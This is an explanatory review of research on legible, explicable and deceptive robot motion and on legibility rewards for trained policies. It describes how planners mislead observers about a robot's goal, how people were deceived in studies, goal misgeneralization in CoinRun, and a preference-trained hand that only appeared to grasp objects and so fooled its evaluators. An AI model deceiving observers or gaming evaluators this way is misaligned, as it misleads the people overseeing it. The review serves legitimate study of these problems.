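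Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish behaviour that follows the person's model of the robot from behaviour that communicates something about the robot's own model, and they place explicable plans in the first group. They also show that explicable planning can be written as an inference problem. The person considers two hypotheses, that her model of the robot is right or that something else is going on. The second hypothesis spreads its probability widely over possible behaviours. An explicable plan makes her as confident as possible in her model.

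In the kitchen example, suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that her model is right and that something else is going on. If her model is right, each plan's probability falls exponentially with its distance. If something else is going on, all three plans are equally likely. She gives her model a probability of 0.04 after seeing the robot take the far door, 0.44 after seeing it stop to fold its arm, and 0.68 after seeing it drive through with the arm already folded. Her model is wrong in all three cases, but the most explicable plan leaves her most confident in it, while the odd-looking detour would have shown her that she was missing something.

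The taxi experiment showed the same effect in people, since those who saw the ordinary explicable plan kept a false belief, which the other plans weakened. As future work, Kulkarni and colleagues mention a robot that deceives people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them. A robot can leave people with false beliefs even when its designers only wanted to avoid confusing them.

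The person in these examples was wrong about an arm or the traffic, but she can also be wrong about the robot's goal. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rover with places to visit that its observer didn't know about. The planner had to make the rover's route look like a sensible way of doing the job she did know about. The better it succeeded, the less reason she had to suspect that the rover was doing anything else.

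## What can an observer conclude from readable behaviour?

If a robot's arm swings towards the plate, the person across the table should become more confident that it is going for the plate. How much more confident depends on how likely a robot with another goal would be to make the same swing. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. For a piece of behaviour b and two goals A and B, it is

P(b | A) ÷ P(b | B)

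This is how much more probable b is under goal A than under goal B. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds of A against B after seeing b = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the example with two objects, the swing through (1.5, 2) has a ratio of 3.1 in favour of the plate, which raises an observer's probability for the plate from 0.5 to the 0.76 given earlier. A hand that rises straight up the middle has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged, although it is a reasonable way to start towards either object.

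### What each kind of behaviour does to belief

Legible behaviour is much more likely given the robot's actual goal than given any other goal the observer considers, so it moves her belief from several possible goals towards that one.

Explicable behaviour changes the observer's beliefs only slightly. She already has a goal in mind for the robot and is judging whether her picture of the robot is right. In the kitchen example, driving through the near door with the arm folded has a ratio of 2.2 in favour of her picture, which changes little if she was already fairly sure of it. The detour through the far door has a ratio of 0.04 and would make her doubt it.

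Predictable behaviour, in the planning researchers' sense, narrows down what the robot will do next, so the relevant ratio compares two ways of finishing the plan. The robot's first actions can make its next steps obvious and still give a ratio of 1 between two goals, if a robot with either goal would continue in the same way.

The 2019 taxonomy by Chakraborti and colleagues sorts the measures in much the same way, by what the observer is unsure of. Legibility reduces ambiguity about goals, while explicability and predictability concern plans for a goal she thinks she knows. Legibility is most useful while the robot is still acting, because the finished result often reveals the goal. The observer may also revise her judgement as the robot acts, because later steps can explain a puzzling start or make a sensible one seem strange. Chakraborti and colleagues knew of no work that dealt with uncertainty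 about goals and plans together. They pointed out that a legible plan for one goal might be an explicable plan for another.

### When the measures disagree

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) puts explicability, legibility and predictability into a single framework. The observer assigns a probability to each model of the robot she can imagine, where a model includes the robot's goal, abilities and costs. She also assigns a probability to "none of these". Explicability is the total probability she gives to the models she can imagine. Legibility is the probability she gives to the robot's real goal, and predictability is the probability she gives to the path it will actually take from here.

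Under "none of these", Sreedharan and colleagues give every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random.

In their example, an office robot can move down, left or right but cannot return to a square. It is delivering coffee, and the floor manager thinks it is probably delivering either coffee or mail. They compare four openings, and the table adds invented numbers to show how the measures differ. Before the robot moves, the manager assigns a probability of 45% to coffee, 45% to mail and 10% to something else. A robot delivering coffee would choose the four openings with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 1% and 0.1%, and a robot delivering mail with 30%, 3%, 1% and 0%. If the robot is doing something else, each opening has a probability of 5%.

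| Opening | Coffee | Mail | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Efficient for coffee only | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Poor for both, with one likely way to finish | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Very poor for coffee, impossible for mail | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 |

The first two openings are explicable, because the manager remains almost sure that the robot has one of the goals she can name. The second is the most legible. The third is the most predictable, since a robot with either goal would continue down the same corridor, but it also makes her doubt that she knows what the robot is doing. A designer who wants people to be able to plan around the robot would therefore choose a different route from one who wants them to know its goal.

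The original legibility score would favour the fourth opening. If the observer considers only mail and coffee, ruling out mail gives coffee a probability of 1, however roundabout the route. If the observer also allows for something else, coffee gets only 0.08. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. They had done only preliminary studies with people, but the trust-region experiment supports their conclusion, since participants who saw the most exaggerated path tended to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

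Including "something else" in an observer's list of possible goals helps only when the behaviour looks odd. The reach for the unlisted jug looked like a mild detour on the way to the plate, so an observer who had not noticed the jug would have had little reason to doubt that the plate was the goal.

### The same formula, used to mislead

Legible motion need not be honest, even though its purpose is to show a goal. The formula only describes how an efficient agent would move if it wanted the plate, and such an agent ignores its audience. Sreedharan and colleagues explicitly assume that the observer does not expect the robot to have a model of her. But a robot that plans legible motion does have one, and chooses its path for the effect on her.

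*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same formula, but its planner minimises the probability of the true goal instead of maximising it. With two objects, this is the same as maximising the probability of the wrong one. If the robot's goal is the plate but it first swings through (−1.5, 2), the probability at that point is 0.24 for the plate and 0.76 for the bottle, the same numbers as for the legible swing with the objects exchanged.

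A robot that wants the plate can mislead the observer by swinging through (−1.5, 2), but this detour adds 1.14 units more to its path than it would if the robot wanted the bottle. The ratio of 3.1 in favour of the bottle therefore holds only if the robot avoids extra distance as strongly as the observer expects. If it is willing to travel another unit or so to mislead her, the swing is much weaker evidence for the bottle than the formula implies.

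The robot also has to reach the plate eventually. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a path-planning result that each goal becomes the most probable one once the robot is within a certain radius of it, so deception can last only until then. In the example the radius is 1 unit, because the plate is more probable than the bottle whenever the hand is nearer to it. An observer who must act before the hand gets that close may be badly wrong about the goal.

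With a different objective, the planner can deceive in other ways, by keeping the two goals equally probable for as long as possible or by switching between suggesting one and the other. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa found these strategies by asking six volunteers and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. The volunteers exaggerated the dot's movement towards the wrong goal in 67% of their attempts at the main scenes.

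### Did it fool people?

In one online experiment, 234 people each watched part of a dot's movement, guessed its goal and rated their confidence. The researchers compared a direct path with three deceptive ones: one drawn by a volunteer, one by an animator and one computed by a planner. All three misled people far more than the direct path did (p < 0.0001). The planner's path was about as deceptive as the animator's, though near the end 65% of viewers guessed its goal correctly. The volunteer's path, which hovered around the wrong object before leaving it, was the most deceptive at that stage.

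Another 313 people each saw one of the planner's three strategies. Exaggeration misled them most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one object, although it was moving straight up the middle and the formula gives this path a ratio of 1.

The method also worked for a real arm with seven joints, which 120 people watched on video. The observer model largely matched how deceived viewers reasoned. One wrote that the first movement would be inefficient if the arm were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm turned towards its real target, some took this turn to be only an adjustment of the grip.

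Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a robot instead of guessing its target from a clip. The participants tried to grab the bottle that the robot was about to take. The robot reached directly in two practice rounds and deceived them in the third. Seven participants thought the deception was deliberate. Of the other five, three assumed that the arm had to move that way, for instance because it needed to stretch out, and two thought that a programmer had designed the motion by hand.

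The two who credited a programmer were nearly right, since the robot was carrying out an objective that its designers had chosen. The three who blamed the mechanics were more seriously mistaken. They had not noticed the deception in this swing, so they would have no reason to expect it in the next.

On 7-point scales, participants rated the robot a better adversary after the deception (p < 0.001) and a less trustworthy one (p < 0.01). They also rated it more engaging, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most ratings changed more among people who thought the deception was intentional, though with groups of seven and five this is only a hint. One participant trusted the robot as much as before because it had not broken any rules. Others said it had played fairly but that they now knew it could trick them.

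### Deceiving the same person again

An observer who has been tricked once can stop taking the movement at face value. Suppose a robot always swings clearly to one side, towards its goal if it is honest and away from its goal if it is deceptive. Let h be the probability that it is honest, and let the two objects be equally likely goals. A robot that wants the plate swings right with probability h, and one that wants the bottle swings right with probability 1 − h. The likelihood ratio of a right swing is therefore

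h ÷ (1 − h)

The probability of the plate after a right swing is then h. If she is certain that the robot is honest, she can be sure of the goal after the swing, which is much stronger evidence than the formula's 0.76. At h = 0.95 the ratio h/(1 − h) is 19, and at h = 0.5 it is 1, so she learns nothing. If she knows that the robot always lies, she can infer that the goal is on the opposite side. The size of the swing hardly matters, as long as she can tell left from right.

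Dragan and colleagues had reached the case of h = 0.5 by a different argument. They treated repeated deception as a game in which the observer wins if she guesses the goal and the robot wins otherwise. The robot's best strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, between deceiving her and being legible.

They tested this on 51 people, who each guessed a dot's goal in six rounds and saw the outcome after each guess. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the exaggerated path had lost much of its effect, and the ambiguous one fooled significantly more people (p < 0.01). Over all six rounds, the two strategies did not differ significantly.

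The mixed strategy produced more wrong guesses than either of the other two strategies. The dot moved deceptively in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and legibly in rounds 3 and 5, and people mostly kept believing it. Part of this result may come from the sequence having more deceptive rounds than legible ones, since someone who believed every movement would have been wrong in four rounds out of six. The researchers expect that over many more rounds, people would believe the dot only half the time.

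Recent work lets the observer reason more about deception. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, analyse a game between an attacker with a secret destination and a defender who must decide which places to protect. In the equilibrium they compute, the attacker chooses randomly between shortest and longer paths, so the defender can't simply infer the destination from the path or assume the path is misleading. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer who learns over repeated encounters. The observer in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) can intervene based on her beliefs, but the planner still treats her as naive.

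### Showing and hiding as one problem

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats showing a goal and hiding it as symmetric planning problems. The observer gets partial information about each action and keeps a list of the goals that are still possible. A plan that hides the goal must leave at least k goals on the list, and a legible plan must leave at most j. The same search algorithm finds both kinds of plan, with changes only to the test for a finished plan and the estimate that guides the search. The two problems are equally hard in the worst case.

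In one of their examples, a robot can assemble a chair or a table while an observer learns only which type of part it is holding. A chair has a seat, a back and legs, and a table has a surface and legs. To show that it is building a chair, the robot should start with the seat or the back. To keep the observer uncertain, it should start with the legs. This observer does not weigh costs, so seeing a part either rules out a goal or leaves the odds unchanged.

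Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, keep the two halves of the problem separate. One part of their system predicts what the observer will believe at each point, and the other plans a route using those predictions. To mislead by exaggeration, the planner charges a cost at each point of

1 + P(true goal) − P(most probable other goal)

For a robot whose goal is the plate, this value is 0.48 at (−1.5, 2) and 1.52 at (1.5, 2), so the planner prefers the left point. Reversing the signs of the two probabilities would make it prefer the right point, and the robot would be legible with no change to the prediction part.

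Savas and colleagues also show that deception is impossible if the observer expects no efficiency at all. Every path then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent's movements can neither mislead nor inform her. An observer who expects efficiency three times as strictly as the one in the example gives the plate a probability of 0.97 after the honest swing and 0.03 after the deceptive one. An observer who can learn more from an honest robot's movements can also be misled more by a dishonest robot.

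A single plan can be readable to one observer and not to another. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati plan for a friendly and a hostile observer at once. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues illustrates this with a truck that must deliver two packages, chosen from two at factory A and two at factory B. Only the friendly observer can tell from barcodes which factory a package came from. If the truck loads one package from each factory, neither observer knows which packages it has. If it loads both from A, only the friendly observer knows.

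*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) presents a similarly neutral planner for cooperative settings, which produces legible, explicable or predictable behaviour depending on the reward term its designer chooses.

### Which goal does the movement show?

A planner that uses the goal-inference formula takes two goals as inputs. The first sets where the path ends, and the second is the goal whose probability the path is meant to raise. If the designer enters the plate for both, the motion is legible. If she enters the plate first and the bottle second, the motion is deceptive, and its opening looks much like that of a robot that is actually reaching for the bottle. In both cases, the motion indicates the second goal. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly point out that an observer cannot tell whether a behaviour is leading her to a true conclusion or a false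 one.

The designers of most of the robots discussed so far want people to understand the robot, so they can be expected to enter its true goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner for legible motion takes a single goal and uses it both as the robot's destination and as the goal its motion should show, so the robot could deceive people only if someone changed the program or gave it the wrong goal. The deceptive planner can also help an honest designer, because a robot that can compute how misleading a movement is can avoid misleading people by accident.

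The reply is enough when the robot will actually pursue the goal its designer entered and the designer wants to inform the person watching. The truck shows why the second condition matters. It cooperates with only one of its observers, and a bystander who assumed its behaviour was meant for her could be wrong. Savas and colleagues suggest, for example, that a delivery drone might hide its destination to protect itself from attack.

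Explicable behaviour is most useful when the observer's model of the robot is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues compare it to a white lie. They suggest a milder version in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal for it and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. They call this a lie by omission because it still leaves her mistaken belief in place.

Even when the reply is correct, the observer needs a reason to believe it, and the movement does not provide one. She may know who built the robot and what for, or she may have often seen it take the object it seemed to be reaching for. The person at the table can check this within seconds of every reach, but a commander following a scout robot on a map might have to wait much longer.

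The designer also has to know the true goal to enter it. With a trained policy, she knows only the goal she intended. A later section examines what happens when she rewards the policy for showing that intended goal.

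## How are learned policies trained to be legible?

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner searches for a legible path each time the robot moves. A robot that acts on a trained policy doesn't do this search, so its designers have to make the policy legible during training or steer it afterwards. In reinforcement learning, they can make it legible through the *reward*, a number that is higher for better steps. In *imitation learning*, the program fits the policy to *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the task, often made while a person controls the robot. To make a policy legible, both methods need a *goal label*, which specifies the goal that the behaviour should show.

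### Adding legibility to the reward

Designers can add the observer's probability to the reward for each step:

reward = task reward + λ × P(labelled goal | path so far)

The path so far includes the new step, and λ sets how much legibility is worth compared with the task.

Suppose again that the hand is at (0, 0), the plate at (1, 4) and the bottle at (−1, 4), and the designers have entered the plate as the label. The hand moves one unit per time step, and the task reward is −1 for each time step until it arrives. After a step straight towards the plate, the hand has 3.12 units to go and the observer model gives the plate a probability of 0.54. After a step towards (1.5, 2), it has 3.22 units to go and the probability is 0.59. Compared with the straight step, the outward step loses 0.10 in task reward by the end of the reach but gains 0.05λ immediately. If only this step's legibility counted,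 the outward step would be better for any λ above about 2. A smaller λ is enough because being further to the right also makes the plate more probable at later steps.

At λ = 2, this reward encourages the robot to prolong the movement, because the outward step adds about 1.17 for legibility and the time penalty subtracts only 1. The robot could get the most reward by hovering on the plate's side of the table and never picking anything up. Subtracting 1 from the probability solves this, because the legibility term is then never positive. The comparison between the two steps stays the same.

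*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) uses a reward of this safer kind. The designer supplies the true goal, and the reward is the negative of the distance between the observer's current belief and complete certainty about that goal. The method covers tasks in which actions can fail. In one example, a robot has to stack blocks to spell ARMS, while the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The most efficient first move is to lift off the S, but that is also the best start for RAMS. The legible robot first puts the R on the A, which makes RAMS harder to spell.

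Miura and Zilberstein include the observer's belief in the description of the robot's situation, because the most legible action depends on what the observer already believes. They warn that a policy that maximises only legibility can be arbitrarily bad at the task. In their driving example, a car speeds up before an intersection to show that it will not yield, and a car rewarded only for legibility might not brake for a vehicle in front of it. They therefore limit how much expected task reward the robot may give up at each step. In the example with the plate, a limit of 0.2 would allow the outward step and a limit of 0.05 would not. Small losses can still add up over many steps, because this limit applies to each step separately, whereas a trust region limits how inefficient the whole path can be.

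A legibility reward can also give the robot too little incentive to finish its task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* describes a maze in which the observer becomes almost sure of the goal well before the agent gets there. After that, the legibility reward hardly changes, and the planner had trouble finding a policy that was certain to reach the goal. Adding the task reward solved the problem.

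### Judging one step at a time

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a simpler reward that they introduced in *Guess what I'm doing* (2022). It is the probability of the labelled objective given only the current situation and action, so the training program doesn't need to keep track of the observer's belief. (The 2025 paper also prints a shortened formula that leaves out the other objectives. Taken literally, it would reward the most efficient action, whether or not that action distinguished one objective from another.)

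Researchers tested one training method on simulated teams of two agents that had to collect food items together. A leader knew the order of the items, and a follower had to infer the next one from the leader's movements. Both agents first learned to do the task well, and then the leader learned to be legible while its partner's policy stayed fixed. Across seven grid sizes, teams with a legible leader needed the same number of steps as ordinary teams or fewer. The follower was a program that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, so the experiment does not show whether people would benefit too.

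Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, adjust the robot's choices after training. They start with several finished policies, one for each thing the robot might be doing, and designate one of them as the policy it is pursuing. This choice is the goal label. The robot then picks the action with the highest value of

expected reward under the labelled policy + α × log P(labelled policy | situation, action)

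Because of the logarithm, an action that would almost rule out the labelled policy has a very low score.

In the main test, an agent moved through a simulated tunnel with patches of four colours. It earned points for crossing patches of its own colour and received a large penalty for hitting an obstacle.

| α | Possible reward collected, own colour | Possible reward collected, other colours | Tunnels finished without a collision | Average probability of the right colour |
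|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 29% | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 15% | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 76% | 14% | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 75% | 11% | 87% | 0.51 |

The ordinary policy was barely more readable than chance (0.25), though this observer judges each step separately and would learn more by combining steps. The legible agent kept away from the other colours. Most of the gain in legibility came by α = 1, while collisions kept rising at higher values. As in the food-collecting test, the observer was simulated and used the same reward estimates as the agent.

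### Rewarding correct guesses

In all these methods, the reward depends on an observer model, which may be wrong about people. A person can supply the reward instead. Wallkötter and colleagues describe a method by Busch and colleagues (2017), who asked an observer to guess the robot's goal and used the answers to reward the policy. The program sets the goal for each attempt, so it can check the guess. The designers don't have to write down what people expect, which was the difficulty with HERB, but every attempt takes up someone's time.

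Zhao and colleagues (2020) used a neural network instead of a person. They trained it on demonstrations to predict which goal an observer would expect after seeing the start of a movement, and then based the reward on its predictions. Bied and Chetouani (2020) also built an observer into reinforcement learning. Persiani and Hellström point out that both methods only work for tasks that end at a goal, and need a measure of distance between any two situations. Such a measure is easy to define for an arm moving towards a plate but not for many other tasks.

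Another drawback, according to Wallkötter and colleagues, is that a policy trained to be legible in one scene usually needs retraining in a new one. They therefore learned only the observer model, so that an ordinary planner could use it in any scene.

### Rewarding expected behaviour

Designers can train for explicable behaviour by changing the extra term in the reward. The observer now knows the goal, and the term measures how well each step matches what she expects, for example

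reward = task reward + λ × log P(step | known goal)

Gong and Zhang's explicable policy search trades task reward against closeness to expected behaviour in this way, using reinforcement learning. For someone who knows that the robot is fetching the plate, the outward step is about 0.9 times as probable as the straight one under the exp(−C) model, so the closeness term lowers its reward by 0.10λ. The same step would get a higher reward under a legibility objective.

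In the maze study, training with the explicability reward alone produced policies that reached the goal, presumably because an observer who knows the goal expects the agent to go there.

### Choosing the most telling demonstrations

Imitation learning needs no reward, but it reproduces whatever the demonstrators did, legible or not. *Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) presents a way to favour the legible demonstrations without human labels.

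One approach uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts with a random sequence of actions and gradually removes the noise. At each step, a neural network estimates which part of the sequence is noise, given the robot's situation and a goal. If the demonstrators reached for a plate in several ways, the policy reproduces all of them. During training, the goal label for each demonstration is the state it ended in.

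When the robot acts, someone has to specify a target and an opposing goal. The program then makes three noise estimates and combines them:

(1 + w) × estimate for the target − αw × estimate for the opposing goal − (1 − α)w × estimate with no goal

(The paper's formula has the target in the second term too, but the text makes clear that this should be the opposing goal.) For a real robot arm, w was 5 and α was 0.9, so the three weights were 6, −4.5 and −0.5.

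If α is 1, the combination roughly multiplies the probability of each movement by its likelihood ratio, raised to the power w. For example, suppose demonstrators reaching for the plate went straight 50% of the time, swung right 40% and swung left 10%, while those reaching for the bottle went straight 50% of the time, swung left 40% and swung right 10%. Going straight has a ratio of 1, and swinging right has a ratio of 4 in favour of the plate. When the robot reaches for the plate, the share of right swings rises from 40% to about 75% with w = 1, and to above 99% with w = 5.

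Strong guidance can push the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, and it often cannot recover from them. Bronars and colleagues therefore reduce the guidance weight w during the movement. On the real arm, they halved it after each batch of actions. This kept the success rate high, and an observer most needs information about the robot's intention at the start.

The guided policy was compared with the same diffusion policy without guidance. In the reaching task, the score was higher the farther the hand stayed from the block it was not reaching for, especially early on, and a score of 1 equals that of the highest-scoring demonstration. In the kitchen tasks, a simulated robot had to operate several objects. Two possible goals differed in a single object, and the score was higher the sooner the robot operated the object that showed which goal it had.

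| Task | Ordinary diffusion policy | With legibility guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a block, simulated | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Reaching for a block, real arm | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Kitchen, easy | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Kitchen, medium | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Kitchen, hard | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The real robot arm succeeded in 97% of attempts with or without guidance. Guidance can only favour legible demonstrations that are in the data. It barely helped in the hard kitchen task because the demonstrators always operated the objects in the same order, and the object that revealed the goal came near the end.

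These scores do not measure what people inferred. The reaching score keeps rising as the hand moves away from the other block, so the exaggerated paths that made people doubt the dot was heading for either object would score well. Similarity to the demonstrations partly limits this, much like a trust region, but the simulated arm's score of 1.14 shows that guidance can push motion beyond the demonstrations. Bronars and colleagues left a study with people for future work.

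### Tuning how much the motion shows

Legibility Diffuser is designed to find the most legible motion, whereas Shi and colleagues let the designer choose how expressive the motion should be. They generated many curved paths to each target and ranked them with the bell-curve observer model. They then converted each path's rank to a number from −1 to 1 and gave the network that number and the target during training. In use, the designer enters a target and a number, one diffusion model generates a matching path, and a second turns the path into actions.

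The comparison with an ordinary diffusion policy used the method's most legible setting and a distance score much like the one for Legibility Diffuser. In a flat simulated scene, the method scored 1.96 and 1.65 for the two targets, against 1.54 and 1.23 for the ordinary policy. With a simulated arm in three dimensions, it scored 3.88 and 3.95, against 3.05 and 3.24. Legibility Diffuser did about as well as the method, and every method reached its target every time.

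As the number went from −1 to 1, the paths changed smoothly from misleading to clear. Shi and colleagues call −1 "maximally ambiguous", but the lowest-ranked path makes the true goal least probable, as the deceptive planner's paths do. They describe 0 as the most predictable setting, but it marks the middle of the ranking, which is the most predictable only if the training paths bend towards and away from the other object about equally often.

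### Being legible only when it helps

Legible motion wastes effort when the goal is already obvious. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, address this by adding two small networks to a trained diffusion policy without changing it. They trained one network on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if another candidate goal lies inside an ellipse stretching from the robot towards its target, and otherwise it takes the efficient path.

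They compared this with an ordinary diffusion policy and with Legibility Diffuser, which they rebuilt because its code was not available. The table shows their results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations.

| Method | Distance from the other block, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
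|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser, rebuilt | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser stayed furthest from the other block, but its paths were nearly as long as the longest demonstrations. The style-conditioned policy was somewhat less clear but took much shorter paths, and in clear scenes it was more efficient than the ordinary policy. All the methods reached the target in over 98% of attempts.

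Adding small networks to a frozen policy could be useful for large general-purpose policies, which cost a lot to retrain. The evidence so far is limited, since the frozen policy had learned each task from only 200 simulated demonstrations. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran their method on a real robot arm, but they have not yet tested whether people find the arm's movements clearer.

### Legible about the commanded goal

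In all of these methods, the goal label comes from outside the policy. Designers write it into the reward, an experimenter sets it before asking for a guess, or a user enters it along with the opposing goal. In Liu and colleagues' shared autonomy, the label is the robot's estimate of what the user wants.

As with the planner that takes two goals, the legibility term or the guidance only makes the movement point towards the labelled goal. If the task reward used the plate as the goal and the legibility term used the bottle, training would produce a deceptive policy.

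If they enter the plate in both, the person at the table who sees the arm swing right can infer that someone commanded the robot to fetch the plate. This is often all she needs to know, because a policy that reliably follows commands will then take the plate. But the label does not depend on what the policy has learned to pursue, and the next section covers cases where the two differ.

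## Does rewarding readable behaviour reveal a trained agent's goal?

A trained agent can be skilful and still pursue the wrong goal. If its designers reward it for showing the intended goal, they may discover the mistake, or the agent may only learn to appear to have that goal. Which happens depends largely on whether the two goals ever lead to different behaviour in training, and on how much the observer can see.

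### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well an agent plays levels it was not trained on. In the version that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Obstacles kill the character on contact, and the agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

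Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal, and distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward was correct throughout, since agents earned it only by collecting the coin. But in training, going to the right-hand end was a perfect proxy for collecting the coin.

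An agent that only runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent trained with the coin always at the end on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that chose at random between running right and jumping or dropping to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

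When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random positions in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably in the test, and more variety in training helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents was harder to correct. They trained it to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide.

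### Adding a legibility reward

Suppose the designers of a CoinRun agent add the legibility reward from the previous section, with "coin" as the label. At each step, the agent then receives the task reward plus

λ × (P(coin | path so far) − 1)

Suppose the observer model has two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level, which start out equally likely. For simplicity, the level is a straight line 10 units long, and the cost is the distance travelled.

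If the coin is at the end of the level, the agent is always equally far from both. The formula therefore gives each goal a probability of 0.5 at every step, whatever the agent does. Every path has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the legibility reward cannot distinguish an agent that has learned to get the coin from one that has learned to go right. Both lose λ/2 per step, which only encourages them to finish in fewer steps.

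Designers who had not thought of the proxy would leave the end of the level off the list of possible goals. They might reward the agent for showing that it was after the coin rather than a gem on a ledge. The agent would learn to keep well away from the ledge, but it would earn just as much for this if it was only heading for the right-hand wall. An observer with the same list would become more confident that it was after the coin, although she had learned nothing about the proxy.

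When a reward doesn't distinguish between two goals, which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for the learning program to learn. An extra reward term could affect this in ways that are hard to predict. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training reward didn't favour colour over shape, but the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

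The legibility reward distinguishes the goals if the coin is somewhere else, such as halfway along, at 5 units. Until the agent reaches the coin, it would run right under either goal, so the probability that its goal is the coin stays at 0.5. If it carries on, that probability falls to 0.12 one unit past the coin and 0.02 two units past it, so the agent loses reward at every further step. But the ordinary reward also distinguishes the goals here, because an agent that misses the coin earns nothing. The improvement from varying 2% of the levels came from the ordinary reward alone.

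The legibility reward might still help the agent learn faster, because it changes as soon as the agent passes the coin. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report a similar effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Simulated robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, which a program had used to generate the comparisons. They suggest that the learned reward gave credit for the steps that usually led to success. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies partly because proxies often give more frequent rewards than the intended goal. Frequent rewards for approaching the coin could remove that advantage. This argument for legibility rewards is reasonable but untested.

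The ordinary reward penalises every proxy that makes the agent miss the coin, including those nobody has thought of, whereas the legibility reward penalises only the goals on the list. Suppose the coin is halfway along the level and the only other candidate goal is a gem at the start. If the agent runs past the coin to the end, the coin's probability of being the goal is above 0.999, because the agent is much further from the gem than from the coin. The legibility reward is then near its maximum, and only the ordinary reward penalises the agent for missing the coin.

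### When the observer sees only part of the scene

Now suppose a wall hides the coin from the observer and a monster guards it. An agent that goes behind the wall and takes the coin looks the same as one that goes behind the wall and waits at a safe distance. Both earn the same legibility reward, because that reward depends on what the observer believes. The task reward still separates them if the game's program records whether the agent has the coin, but not if the designers rely on an observer's judgement.

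Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on the total reward in it. The agent learned to maximise the predicted reward while people went on comparing new clips. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

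OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes using the same method to train a hand to grasp objects. In some attempts the hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the clips could not see depth, so they could not tell this from a real grasp. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

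This reward was for approval rather than legibility, but a legibility reward would have had the same flaw. For example, the viewpoint method of Nikolaidis and colleagues measures distances in the flat image that the observer sees. A hand directly in front of the object appears to be at the object in that image, so the method gives it the same probability as a hand that has reached the object. The method helps a planner that is really reaching for the object allow for the observer's viewpoint, but using it as a reward would reward a trained agent for exploiting that viewpoint.

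OpenAI writes that the policy tricked the evaluators, but the policy need not have had any internal representation of them. Some movements happened to look like grasping, the evaluators preferred them, and training made those movements more common.

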